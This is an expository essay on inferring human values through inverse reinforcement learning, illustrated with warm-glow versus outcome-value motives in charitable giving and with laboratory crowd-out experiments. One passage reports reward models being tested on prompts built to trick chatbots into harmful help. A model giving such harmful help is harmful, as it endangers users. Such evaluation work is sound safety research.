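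Such assumptions can help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes improved the inferred rewards. But a wrong assumption may produce no visible error. The noisy-choice rule, for instance, can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, the method therefore still returns a well-defined reward function when people did not choose by that rule, but the function may not be theirs. Likewise, a learner that mistook the shoppers' sums for prices would get ρ = 0.02 with no sign of the mistake.

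Another option, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn how values turn into actions from behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known. Researchers could tell people that a token is worth a tenth of a cent, then ask one group what they would pay for 2,000 tokens and another what they would pay for 200,000. Everyone presumably prefers $200 to $2, so nearly equal offers would show that people were misreporting how much they valued the tokens. But people can calculate what tokens are worth, and may report the value of birds quite differently. The learner would have to assume that they report both in the same way.

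The learner could also ask people whether they would rather save more birds. Most would presumably say yes, but the learner would then need a theory of when people describe their values correctly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that these descriptions change with details as trivial as question order. In experiments on choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them.

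A further possibility is to model *why* people value something. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen that person near one. We infer it from other things the stranger values, such as health. The paper writes the value of an outcome *o* as

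V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*),

where *r*(*o*) is the value of the outcome for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is the difference the person expects *o* to make to another valued outcome *x*, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. Someone might want a flu vaccination only because it makes flu less likely. An ordinary utility function records how much the person wants the vaccination but not the reason, so a learner that has only this function can't infer that the person also wants to avoid flu.

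How much a household's offer should rise with the number of birds saved depends on why it cares about them. If it values each bird for its own sake, saving more birds should be worth more to it. But suppose it cares only about whether the flyway's waterfowl survive as a population, and would pay $4,000 to turn certain collapse into certain survival. If it believes that saving 2,000 birds reduces the risk of collapse by 2 percentage points, and that saving 200,000 reduces it by 2.2, it should offer $80 and $88. (These figures are invented to match the survey.) The household reasons correctly from its belief to nearly equal offers, but the belief is almost certainly false, since 2,000 birds are a tiny fraction of the flyway's 8.5 million.

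De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system in such a case should help with what the person wants or with what they would want if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who values smoking only because they believe it is nearly harmless. The approach also makes the normative assumption that people's values fit together rationally. Still, it gives the learner something definite to ask the shoppers, namely what they think happens if the birds die.

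### When respondents answered different questions

People answering the same survey can mean different things by their answers. Suppose nine respondents in ten write $88.80 whatever the number of birds, because that amount suits their feelings. The tenth values each bird at about 0.04 cents, so they write 81 cents for 2,000 birds and $80.81 for 200,000. The averages are $80 and $88, as in the survey. A learner that fits one warm glow and one value per bird to everybody again gets a glow of $79.92 and a value of $0.00004 per bird, which describes none of the respondents. It would conclude that each household values saving 200,000 birds at $8.08, although a tenth of them value it ten times as highly and the others' answers don't show how much they value it.

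Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. They study data in which people say which of two options they prefer. The learner gives each option a single utility and fits these utilities with the noisy-choice rule, as developers often do when they train language models on human ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a dataset mixes people with different preferences, the fitted utilities rank the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to another one drawn at random.

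An invented example shows how this can go wrong. People compare a state programme that saves 200,000 birds with two nets they could sponsor themselves, a large one that saves 2,000 and a small one that saves 1,000. Sixty percent rank the options by the number of birds saved. The other 40 percent want to help personally, so they rank the large net first, the small net second and the state programme last.

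| | Preferred to the state programme | Preferred to the large net | Preferred to the small net | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Large net | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Small net | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The large net comes first in the Borda count, although most people prefer the state programme to either net. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. If the researchers leave out the small net, the state programme wins by 60 percent to 40. The inferred value of saving 200,000 birds relative to 2,000 therefore depends on which other options were on the list.

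Comparisons reveal only the order of the options, so someone who thinks 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000 has no more influence than someone who thinks they matter slightly more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. A model trained on their comparisons will rate that information low, even though it helps a minority far more than it bothers the majority. They prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has. The order comes out right if the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every option in the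 same way. The wish to help personally does not act like such noise, because it always favours the sponsored nets.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one model on each half of the data and one on the whole, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the combined model. The combined model followed neither instruction consistently, and its scores did not show that the raters had been given two different instructions.

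To detect such mixtures, they estimate a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They calculate *r*², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the options; the rest comes from hidden context. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. If *r*² dropped similarly when researchers pooled several bird surveys, that would suggest that respondents had answered different questions, though it would not show what the questions were.

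*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that anonymous data in which people must pick one of two options can't separate lasting disagreement from noise or from a hidden answer of "neither". If 60 percent of answers favour the larger rescue, it could be that 60 percent of people always prefer it and the rest never do, that everyone picks it 60 percent of the time, or that 20 percent always prefer it and the rest toss a coin. Asking each person twice would help distinguish these cases, because the two answers would match 100, 52 and 60 percent of the time respectively. Letting people abstain would reveal the coin-tossers more directly.

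A learner can also fit several sets of values instead of one. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) does this for judgements about who should get humanitarian aid first. Nowak warns that fitting a single reward function to people from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. The model combines eight sets of weights based on data about each participant. Nowak tested it on 5.6 million simulated sessions whose values were fixed in advance. The model ranked the criteria for giving aid in the correct order, but only partly recovered the hidden groups, scoring 0.671 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

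Nowak has not yet trained the model on real judgements, which, according to the paper, have no answer key. Even if a similar model correctly separated the shoppers whose sums stay flat from those whose sums rise, the sums alone would not show whether the first group has flat values or merely reports its values that way.

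## Whether inverse reinforcement learning can separate the act from the outcome

If a learner only sees people pay for rescues that nobody else would carry out, it can't tell warm glow from outcome value. It can often separate them if it also sees what the same people do when someone else would probably carry out the rescue. A model with a single choice shows why this works and what the learner has to assume.

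### A choice between giving and keeping

A person can give a sum of money or keep it. Giving costs *c* and secures help for *N* people. If the person keeps the money, the *N* people still get help with probability *q*, perhaps from a foundation. The person gets warm glow *w* only by giving (*w* no longer stands for income), and gets outcome value *v*(*N*) whenever the *N* people receive help, whoever provides it.

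Giving is therefore worth *w* + *v*(*N*) − *c*, and keeping is worth *q*·*v*(*N*) on average. The difference is

*w* + *v*(*N*)(1 − *q*) − *c*.

Outcome value counts only to the extent that the gift changes the outcome, while the glow counts in full. Under the noisy-choice rule, the chance of giving is

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[*w* + *v*(*N*)(1 − *q*) − *c*])),

where β again measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The table compares two people when β is 1 and giving costs 2.

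| | Glow *w* | Outcome value *v* | Chance of giving when *q* = 0 | Chance of giving when *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impure altruist | 2 | 1 | 73% | 52% |
| Pure altruist | 0 | 3 | 73% | 15% |

When nobody else will help, only the sum *w* + *v* affects the choice. That sum is 3 for both people, so watching them make this choice a million times would not distinguish them. When help is 90 percent likely to arrive anyway, the pure altruist has little reason to give, but the impure altruist still gets the warm glow. Over 50 such choices, the impure altruist would give about 26 times and the pure altruist about 8 times.

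The *log-odds* of giving, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of giving to the chance of keeping, make the method more general. They equal β[*w* + *v*(*N*)(1 − *q*) − *c*], so a researcher can isolate each unknown by changing one feature of the situation.

| What the researcher changes | Effect on the log-odds of giving | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The chance *q* that help arrives anyway | They fall by β·*v*(*N*) as *q* goes from 0 to 1 | How much of the motive is outcome value |
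| The number of people *N*, repeating the test at each number | The size of that fall changes with *v*(*N*) | How outcome value grows with scale |
| The known cost *c* | They fall by β for each extra unit of cost | The scale, so that *w* and *v* come out in money |

For the impure altruist, raising *q* from 0 to 0.9 lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0.1. Dividing this fall of 0.9 by the change in *q* gives an outcome value of 1. For the pure altruist, the log-odds fall by 2.7, from 1 to −1.7, so the outcome value is 3.

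The cost has to vary because the learner usually doesn't know β. At the original cost, whatever *q* is, the pure altruist gives exactly as often as someone with a glow of 1, an outcome value of 1.5 and a β of 2. Raising the cost to 3 while *q* is 0 separates them, since the pure altruist then gives 50 percent of the time and the other person 27 percent.

By the same formula, a perfectly reliable chooser would pay at most *w* + *v*(*N*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0, this is 3 for both people, but when *q* is 0.9, it is 2.1 for the impure altruist and 0.3 for the pure altruist. The Atlanta survey described birds that would go on drowning unless households paid, so even sincere answers would have measured only the sum of *w* and *v*(*N*). A questionnaire in which the pond owners might install the nets anyway would have revealed more about motives.

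### What the donor believes and takes credit for

The *q* in the formula is the donor's own estimate, which may differ from the researcher's. Suppose the pure altruist thinks help is only a third as likely as the researcher says. Giving then changes the outcome by 1 − *q*/3 in this person's eyes, and the outcome value at stake is

3(1 − *q*/3) = 3 − *q* = 2 + 1·(1 − *q*).

The last expression also describes an impure altruist with a glow of 2 and an outcome value of 1. The two people therefore behave identically at every stated *q* and every cost, and a learner that took the stated figures at face value would infer a glow that doesn't exist.

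Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is a general problem, because choices alone don't determine both preferences and beliefs. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Another approach is to start from known goals and estimate beliefs. They cite a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win and estimated what the players believe about their serves. Researchers can't make a similar assumption about donors, because donors' goals are what they are trying to infer. They can instead ask donors how likely they think help is to arrive, or let donors watch a draw from an urn decide whether it does.

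The result also depends on the source of the glow. If donors take credit for everyone their gift reaches, including those the foundation would have helped anyway, the glow includes a term *g*(*N*) that does not depend on *q*. The learner can still separate this term from outcome value, because people with this kind of glow keep giving even when help is almost certain to arrive without them, and give more often when *N* is larger.

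Donors may instead take credit only for the difference they make. The extra glow is then *g*(*N*)(1 − *q*), and giving is better than keeping by

*w* + [*g*(*N*) + *v*(*N*)](1 − *q*) − *c*.

Now *g* and *v* appear only as a sum, however the researcher varies *q*, *N* and *c*. Someone with *g* = 2 and *v* = 1 behaves exactly like the pure altruist. Donors who partly discount their credit fall in between, and the learner records the discounted part as outcome value.

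No single choice of this kind can separate warm glow from concern for the outcome, because whenever a choice improves the outcome, the person who made it can take credit for the improvement. A series of choices might separate them. Suppose a donor could either tell the foundation about a village, which it would then support every year, or say nothing and personally pay for the help each year. A pure altruist would tell the foundation. Someone who gets new warm glow from each year's help, and values that glow more than the money the help costs, may prefer to say nothing, unless they also take credit for everything the foundation does later.

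### What one environment leaves open

The theory of inverse reinforcement learning covers such series of choices. An *environment* consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the *discount factor* γ, which multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely.

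Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that follows the noisy-choice rule and plans ahead. The learner knows β, the environment and how often the agent takes each action in each state. They prove that for any such behaviour π, and any function φ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function *f* produces π and makes φ(*s*) the total reward the agent expects from state *s* onwards:

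*f*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) ln π(*a* | *s*) + φ(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) φ(*s*′).

Here T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and the sum is over all possible next states. Since any φ is allowed, behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined.

If the donor's problem has two states, people in need and people safe, there are four rewards, one for giving and one for keeping in each state. The learner observes only two numbers, the chance of giving in each state, which leaves two degrees of freedom in the rewards. One is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward never changes a choice. The other lets the learner move reward from the act of giving to the state that follows it, so a glow of 2 and an outcome value of 1 can become a glow of 0 and an outcome value of 3 without any change in behaviour.

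More data from the same environment doesn't remove this freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. Even there, behaviour determines the reward only up to such transfers and changes to the reward for events that never happen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

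The learner can still answer some questions without separating the motives. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a quantity is identifiable if it is the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. A charity that knows β can predict how a higher cost would affect giving while nobody else is ready to help, because the answer depends only on *w* + *v*, but it can't predict what will happen when a foundation enters the field.

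### What several environments add

If one environment is not enough, the learner can watch the agent in others, which Amin and Singh let the learner choose. Their agent is perfectly rational and gets its reward only from the states it reaches. No experiment can determine the zero point or units of this reward, or rule out a reward that is the same in every state, since any behaviour is optimal under it. Amin and Singh call these limits *representational* and consider them superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because better experiments can remove it.

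In their method, the learner first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the learner places each state on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner can arrange any transitions, the number of environments needed grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

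Amin and Singh accept that this is unrealistic, and also study a learner that can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best of 1,300 attempts to infer these values from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Two environments can be enough if the agent chooses noisily. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. They call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

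φ₁(*s*) − γ₁ Σ T₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) φ₁(*s*′) = φ₂(*s*) − γ₂ Σ T₂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) φ₂(*s*′)

can hold for every state and action only when φ₁ or φ₂ is constant. In that case, Cao and colleagues prove, either no reward function fits both agents, or exactly one does, up to an added constant. The units are no longer in doubt because the learner knows β, and the agent's mistakes show how large the differences in reward are.

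That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it to calculating the rank of a matrix. For each action, they place *I* − γ₁T₁ and *I* − γ₂T₂ side by side, where *I* is the identity matrix, and then stack the results for all the actions. With *n* states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, that is, that many independent equations.

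The donor's problem passes this test. Suppose that people who are safe fall back into need with some fixed probability, whatever the donor does, and that *q* is 0 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. With two states, the matrix needs rank 3. The equations for giving to people in need and for people who are already safe imply that φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. The equation for keeping then becomes 0 × Δ = 0.9 × Δ, where Δ is the difference in φ between safety and need. So Δ is zero, φ is constant, and the rank is 3, which means the learner can recover both *w* and *v*.

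The test assumes exact knowledge, which real data may not come close to providing. Suppose a researcher observes the impure altruist make 100 choices in each of two environments. The standard error of the estimated outcome value is about 0.3 if *q* is 0 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, but about 3, or three times the value itself, if *q* is 0 and 0.1. Cao and colleagues warn that nearly identical environments give unstable answers, and Rolland and colleagues calculate how accurately the learner must know the transition probabilities for the rank to be reliable.

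Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ambiguity in one environment can be larger if the agent follows a different choice rule or faces constraints. For example, a donor who stops giving in November because the year's charity budget has run out may look like someone who no longer cares. All these theorems also assume that the rule that turns values into choices is known, although Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't establish it.

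### Other people's giving as something beyond the donor's control

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, no number of agents in different environments can identify the full reward function, even up to a constant. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's action or anything else in the state. The weather is an example. A learner could add five points to a farmer's reward for every sunny day without changing any of the farmer's choices, because the farmer can't influence the sun.

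If a foundation sets its budget without regard to what the donor does, the budget is exogenous, and the donor's gifts can't show whether the donor is pleased that the foundation is generous. But the theorem doesn't prevent the learner from identifying *w* and *v*. Glow is the difference between giving and keeping, and outcome value is the difference between people being safe and being in need. The learner can measure both at a fixed budget, where any extra reward that depends only on the budget cancels out.

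Changes in the budget can even help. Each change alters *q*, so it works like a new environment if the learner assumes that the donor doesn't care about the budget for its own sake. The foundation's giving is not exogenous if the foundation responds to the donor, for example by matching each gift or withdrawing a dollar for every dollar given.

It matters more whether the foundation would help the *same* people. Suppose it has already helped *H* others elsewhere, and the donor's gift would add *N* more. Giving is then better than keeping by

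*w* + *v*(*H* + *N*) − *v*(*H*) − *c*.

If every person helped matters equally to the donor, *v*(*H* + *N*) − *v*(*H*) is the same for any *H*. A pure altruist with these values would not give less when the foundation helps more people elsewhere, so a learner that inferred warm glow from steady giving would be wrong. Researchers who use crowd-out to measure warm glow therefore need to know whether money from other sources replaces the donor's contribution or adds to it.

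A learner may also be able to predict behaviour without identifying the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents in a 400-state grid world where wind pushed them off course. The recovered reward was wrong, as their theorem implies. But after the learner had observed four agents in different winds, the reward was good enough to train an agent that behaved optimally under new wind patterns. This works if observing another agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further.

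Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity completely. In a model of a firm that invests under changing productivity it can't control, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, all known quantities, the learner could recover all three weights exactly. The give-or-keep model makes a similar assumption when it describes the donor's motives with one number for glow and one outcome value for each *N*. If it leaves out a motive, such as the wish for approval, the learner will attribute that motive's effect to the ones it includes.

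### Reward functions with no place for the act

Many others besides Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on states. The assumption is appealing because it can make a reward identifiable from a single environment. One popular method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's and tries to extract a reward from the classifier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that the method recovers the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold. The reward must depend only on states, the same action in the same state must always have the same result, the possible transitions must link the states closely enough, and the training must reach its exact optimum. If the reward may also depend on actions, the original ambiguity returns.

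For a donor, though, the assumption rules out warm glow. The cost of giving still counts, because money in the bank is part of the state. But the states "people safe" and "people in need" don't record who did the helping, so a reward for the act has nowhere to go. The learner has to explain the same log-odds with an outcome value *v̂* alone:

*v̂*(1 − *q*) = *w* + *v*(1 − *q*), so *v̂* = *v* + *w*/(1 − *q*).

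The impure altruist's true outcome value is 1, but the learner estimates it as 3 if nobody else would help and 21 if help is 90 percent likely to arrive anyway. The learner overestimates how much the donor cares about the outcome by more when the gift achieves less.

The error also makes donors seem less sensitive to scale than they are. Suppose a donor gets a warm glow worth 2 from helping and values the outcome in proportion to the number of people helped, at 0.1 for 10 people and 1 for 100. If nobody else would help, the learner assigns these outcomes values of 2.1 and 3. It therefore infers that the donor values the larger outcome only 43 percent more than the smaller one, when the donor actually values it ten times as much.

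Comparing environments can expose the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain an agent's behaviour only if a single set of state values accounts for all the differences in how often the agent takes each action. Most behaviour fails this test, and they suggest a least-squares fit as one option in that case. A least-squares fit to the impure altruist's log-odds at *q* = 0 and *q* = 0.9 gives an outcome value of about 3.2. It predicts a gift 16 percent of the time at *q* = 0.9, but the true rate is 52 percent. A designer could find this error by checking the predictions, but not with data only from *q* = 0, where the fit would be perfect.

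Economists often make a different assumption, that the reward of one *anchor action* in each state is known. They often set it to zero. This assumption can cause the opposite error, but Kang proves that it is enough to identify every other reward from one environment. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor action was replacing the engine, which had a known price.

Treating the donor's choice to keep the money as the anchor removes outcome value from the model. This anchor seems natural because nothing happens, but a donor who keeps the money while people are safe still enjoys their safety, and the anchor sets that reward to zero. The learner then attributes everything to the act. In the table, each learner has data on the impure altruist only at *q* = 0.

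| | Glow *w* | Outcome value *v* | Predicted chance of giving when *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2 | 1 | 52% |
| Reward depends only on states | 0 | 3 | 15% |
| Keeping is worth zero in every state | 3 | 0 | 73% |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair as long as the environment stays the same, since any anchor reproduces the observed behaviour there. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also defends an arbitrary anchor when the goal is only to find some reward that fits. Rawat and Rust are concerned with predictions for new environments, which can be wrong even when the model fits the original data perfectly. Separating glow from outcome value requires such predictions, so their warning applies here.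 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows more general normalisations, with the anchor action as a special case, but these must also be true of the donor for the split between *w* and *v* to be meaningful.

A designer who wants to keep state-only rewards can include in the state who made the people safe. "People safe because of the donor" and "people safe because of the foundation" are then separate states, and the glow is the difference between their rewards. The learner still needs data on the donor at more than one *q*, because data at a single *q* can't determine the values of both states. It also can't use Amin and Singh's unrestricted experiments, which would require putting people in the state of having given when they have not.

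## Tests with human donors and simulated agents

Since the 1990s, economists have tested how people's gifts change when others provide the same help, mostly in laboratories. They wanted to know how far public spending displaces private charity. Computer scientists later asked what such behaviour reveals about people's motives, and several have studied this with cooks in simulated kitchens.

### Measuring crowd-out

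In the usual experiment, researchers take money from the donor, give it to the cause, and measure how much the donor's own gift falls. A pure altruist cuts the gift by the full amount taken, while someone who also gets warm glow cuts it by less.

Gary Bolton and Elena Katok ran a simple version in 1998 with the dictator game. In one treatment a person started with $18 and a stranger with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. A pure altruist who gives $5 in the first treatment leaves the stranger with $7, so they should give $2 in the second. The participants' gifts fell by less than $3, but later accounts differ on how much less. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues put the crowd-out at 74 percent. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, report that the average gift fell by 86 cents, which is 29 percent of $3. The figures are hard to reconcile,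 though both are well short of complete crowd-out.

Other laboratory experiments found anything from no crowd-out to complete crowd-out. In a 1993 experiment by Andreoni, participants paid into a public fund, and a $2 transfer reduced their contributions by $1.43, a crowd-out of 71 percent. Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann repeated that experiment in 2004 and found complete crowd-out. A 2012 study by Timothy Gronberg and others found 90 percent, which was significantly below 100. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Michael Johnston (2005) found either no crowd-out or complete crowd-out, depending on how they described the tax.

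None of Andreoni's models easily explains the last result, because the description changes none of the quantities in the utility function. Eckel and her co-authors took it as support for pure warm glow. That makes sense if donors who see the tax as their own contribution get the glow from it and give that much less, while donors who don't see it that way give as before. What counts as "my gift" would then depend on the wording, and a learner would need to know how the donor understood it.

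Studies of real charities find much less crowd-out. Korenok and colleagues list several with estimates between 0 and 30 percent, and one of about 50 percent. But a charity that receives a government grant may change its fundraising, and donors may not know about the grant. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems, which is the main reason to prefer them here.

Complete crowd-out doesn't prove that donors care about the recipient. Korenok and colleagues give the example of a dictator who wants both people to end up with the same amount. If the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, the dictator gives $5. If $1 is first transferred to the recipient, leaving them with $9 and $1, the dictator gives $4. The gift falls by exactly the amount of the transfer, as a pure altruist's would, but the dictator may care only about equal shares.

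### Giving when the charity gains nothing

Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) tried to isolate warm glow by ensuring that participants' gifts did not change how much a charity received. The experimenter set aside a donation to the charity and reduced it by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. Mayo (2017), in *Decomposing Altruism*, reports that 57 percent of participants still gave something, and that gifts averaged 20 percent of the money participants had received. In the give-or-keep model, this is the case where help is certain to arrive anyway, so a participant weighs only the warm glow against the cost of giving.

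Mayo calls this strong evidence of warm glow, but the design allows other explanations. Each dollar a participant gave saved the experimenter a dollar, so a participant who wanted to spare the research budget had an ordinary altruistic reason to give. Some people may not have understood the offsetting cut, or not believed it. Others may have felt they were expected to donate because the experimenter gave them money and then mentioned a charity. The amount given was also similar to what people give when the recipient benefits. In the budgets of Korenok and colleagues that most resembled a standard dictator game, people passed an average of 23 percent to a stranger who actually received it. The two groups and recipients differed, so the comparison is loose, but perhaps some participants give about a fifth of their money whenever they are asked to in an experiment.

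Mistakes are a further problem because nobody can give less than nothing, so any error by someone who wants to keep everything counts as generosity. Suppose each person has $10, can give any whole number of dollars and gets no benefit from giving. Under the noisy-choice rule, with β at 0.56 per dollar, 57 percent of them would still give something, and the average gift would be 13 percent of the $10. But people that careless would also choose $9 over $10 more than a third of the time, which is hard to believe of most students. Mistakes could therefore account for some of the giving, but probably not most of it.

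This experiment would provide no information about outcome value, even if it were run perfectly, because a participant who gives $2 might care a lot about the charity's work or not at all.

### Books for a child after a fire

The most informative experiment so far is by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues. They measured crowd-out in the same people at a low and a high level of giving by others, reasoning that a single measurement can't show how much of the motive for giving is warm glow.

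The table uses four donors, each with $40, to illustrate the problem. Their utility is the weighted sum of logarithms introduced with Andreoni's models, and the weight not listed is on the donor's own consumption. The weights come from Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, and the gifts and the last column are calculated from their formula. Crowd-out here is the share of a small tax that the donor subtracts from the gift.

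| Weight on the total | Weight on own gift | Gift when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $10 | Crowd-out when others give $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | $5 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $16 | 80% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $27 | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.80 | $32 | 80% | 80% |

An economist who measured crowd-out only when others give $10 would find 80 percent for all four donors, including the last, who doesn't care about the outcome. That donor always gives 80 percent of what they have, so a $1 tax lowers their gift by 80 cents. The donor in the top row barely seeks warm glow. But once others give $40, this donor has almost no reason to add to the total, and gives the small remaining amount almost entirely for the warm glow.

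These donors also give different amounts, so anyone who trusted the formula could tell them apart without a second measurement. The second measurement is needed to test the formula itself, because the model predicts that an impure altruist's crowd-out falls as others give more.

The test required a cause that nobody else was giving to. The researchers worked with a chapter of the American Red Cross in southwestern Pennsylvania that gives families shelter, clothing and food after house fires, but had nothing for the children. Each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh was paired with a different child, aged between 1 and 12, whose home had burned. A foundation would give a fixed sum for books for that child, and the researchers stressed in the instructions that only the student could add to it.

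Every student made six decisions, in one of six random orders, and the researchers carried out one of the six.

| Foundation gives | Student has $40 | Student has $46 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Decision A | Decision B |
| $10 | Decision C | |
| $28 | Decision D | Decision E |
| $34 | Decision F | |

Going from decision B to decision C moves $6 from the student to the foundation's gift, which amounts to a $6 tax when others give little. Going from E to F does the same when others give a lot. A pure altruist would leave the child with the same total in both decisions of each pair.

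The procedure also made approval an unlikely motive. Students identified their decisions only by a number on a slip of paper, and the person who handed out the sealed payments had not prepared them. Anyone who wanted a thank-you from the Red Cross had to give up anonymity. One randomly chosen student watched the whole procedure and went along to post the cheques, so the others could be confident the money was real.

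The students gave an average of $20.82, about half of what they had. One never gave anything, and five gave everything each time. When the foundation gave little, crowd-out was 97 percent, which was not significantly different from complete crowd-out. When the foundation gave a lot, crowd-out was 82 percent, significantly below 100 percent. The result at the high level indicates impure altruism, but a study that measured only at the low level would have found pure altruism. This may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier experiments, although those also differed in their participants and the charitable causes they used.

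The evidence that crowd-out fell is weaker than it appears from the two figures. A test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.07, so a gap this large could fairly easily be due to chance. A related comparison is more convincing. Between decisions A and C, and again between D and F, the foundation gives $6 more while the student's own money stays the same. For each extra dollar from the foundation, students gave 64 cents less at the low level and about 42 cents less at the high level, and the difference between those two amounts has a p-value of 0.013. A pure warm-glow giver would not have reacted to the foundation at all, but the students' reaction was statistically significant at both levels.

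### How much of the giving was warm glow

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then fitted the logarithmic formula to all the decisions at once. For a single typical student, the weight on the total was 0.594 (standard error 0.025) and the weight on the student's own gift was 0.021 (standard error 0.009). Warm glow therefore made up only 3.4 percent of the weight on giving, though it was probably not zero.

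The formula fits the low budgets better than the high ones. With these weights, it predicts crowd-out of about 98 percent when the foundation gives little and 90 percent when it gives a lot, compared with the measured 97 and 82 percent. A single set of weights can't capture the differences between 85 students, so the researchers also estimated weights for each student.

| Type of donor | Students | Share |
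|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 37 | 43.5% |
| Impure altruist | 33 | 38.8% |
| Pure warm-glow giver | 8 | 9% |
| Could not be classified | 7 | 8% |

Most of the unclassified students gave everything or nothing in all six decisions, which provides very little information about their weights. Among the impure altruists, only five put more weight on their own gift than on the total. The share of warm glow had a median of 2.6 percent but a mean of 21 percent, because a minority of students cared about little else. A learner that fitted one reward function to the whole group would miss that minority. The individual labels are also somewhat uncertain, since each is based on six decisions.

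The experiment varied how much money the foundation gave for one child's books, but not how many children received books. More money meant better books, perhaps hardbound picture books instead of cheap paperbacks. The students' giving therefore shows how quickly the value of better books levels off, but has no bearing on whether they would think ten children's books worth ten times as much as one child's. The researchers also assumed that the value levels off logarithmically, and estimated only the weight in front of the logarithm.

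The 0.594 may also include a kind of warm glow. Suppose a student cares only about the improvement they personally make. If the foundation gives *H* and the total is *G*, the value of that improvement is

ln *G* − ln *H*.

The student can't change *H*, so the best gift is the same as for someone who values ln *G*. The glow that the experiment found to be small is the kind that depends on the dollars given. Telling students that only they could add to the books may have encouraged them to think about the difference they were making.

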